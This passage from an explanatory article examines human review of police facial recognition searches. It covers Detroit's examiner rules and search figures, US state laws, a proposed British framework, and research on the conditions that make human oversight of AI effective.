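The examiner's report must show the detective the original probe and any edited version, list anything that makes the image unreliable, and warn that every result is wrong if the culprit isn't in the database. It must also give the number and dates of the candidate's other photographs on file, which is part of the information Bhatta and colleagues' check needs. The report doesn't have to include where those photographs ranked, so a detective might not notice that a recent one was missing from the results,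 as one was in Williams's case.

Detroit's police ran nine searches in 2025, according to the local news site BridgeDetroit. That was 91% fewer than in 2023, which implies about 100 that year. The department attributes the drop to the stricter rules. Only one of the nine searches produced a lead, whereas 60% of the 115 requests in 2020 produced a possible match. The reviewers may have become more cautious, but nine searches are too few to tell, and a low rate of leads could also mean more missed matches.

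The city still doesn't measure whether its reviewers are right. The Detroit Police Department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2026) counts searches, crimes, leads and policy violations. The settlement's rules also require a yearly evaluation, based on factors such as lawsuits and the number of cases in which the technology helped, but not tests with known answers. The department told BridgeDetroit it had no figures on how many searches had led to arrests or convictions. It had finished the audit of past arrests that the settlement required but didn't immediately provide the findings.

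### State laws and British proposals

At least 15 US states restrict or regulate police use of facial recognition, BridgeDetroit reported in 2026. New Jersey, for instance, requires police to tell defendants when they have used it. This disclosure lets the defence challenge an identification that began with a facial recognition search, but it doesn't make reviewers more accurate.

Washington State's 2020 law requires "meaningful human review" when government agencies use facial recognition for decisions with legal effects. It defines this as review by trained people who have the authority to change the decision. Agencies must also test the software under working conditions before using it for such decisions, but the law has no similar requirement to test the reviewers.

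British police search recorded images under their general powers, subject to data protection, equality and human rights law. In December 2025 the Home Office opened a consultation on a dedicated legal framework. That month it also said that trained officers would carefully review search results, which promised only that people would be involved. A British law could require tests of the officers as well as the software and make forces publish the test results, ideally with separate figures for searches where the person wasn't on file.

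### Reasons for review besides accuracy

Human review may be worth keeping even where it doesn't reduce errors. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) gives accountability and keeping human judgement in decisions that affect people's lives as ethical reasons for it. Detroit's forms name the examiner, the second examiner, the supervisor and the officers who approve an arrest. A court can question those people about what they saw and why they were convinced, but a similarity score comes with no reasons.

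A person who has been wrongly matched also needs someone who can reconsider the decision. Angela Lipps had bank records that placed her in another state, but they didn't help her until someone with the power to drop the case looked at them, which required no skill at comparing faces.

People can also refuse to run a search. Detroit's examiners must reject requests that don't concern a serious violent crime or home invasion, that lack reasonable suspicion, or that come with an unsuitable image. The rules also forbid searches based only on someone's political views or religion. Software could check image quality, but it can't easily judge whether an officer has good grounds for suspicion. The low-resolution experiment by Merino and colleagues suggests that refusing the worst images should also reduce errors.

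Accountability can go wrong if the reviewer takes the blame for an error most people would have made. After Woodruff's arrest, Detroit's police leaders defended the software and strongly faulted a detective, according to Biometric Update's *Detroit police change facial recognition procedure as falsely accused woman sues*. The detective may have deserved it, but punishing one person doesn't fix a procedure that lets a witness choose from a lineup built around a look-alike.

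Faas and colleagues cite four conditions for effective oversight. The reviewer must have the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own actions and the motivation to do the job properly. In their workshops, people had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. A manager who sets such a workload shares responsibility for the errors that get through, so the record of a review should include how much time the reviewer had as well as who signed it.
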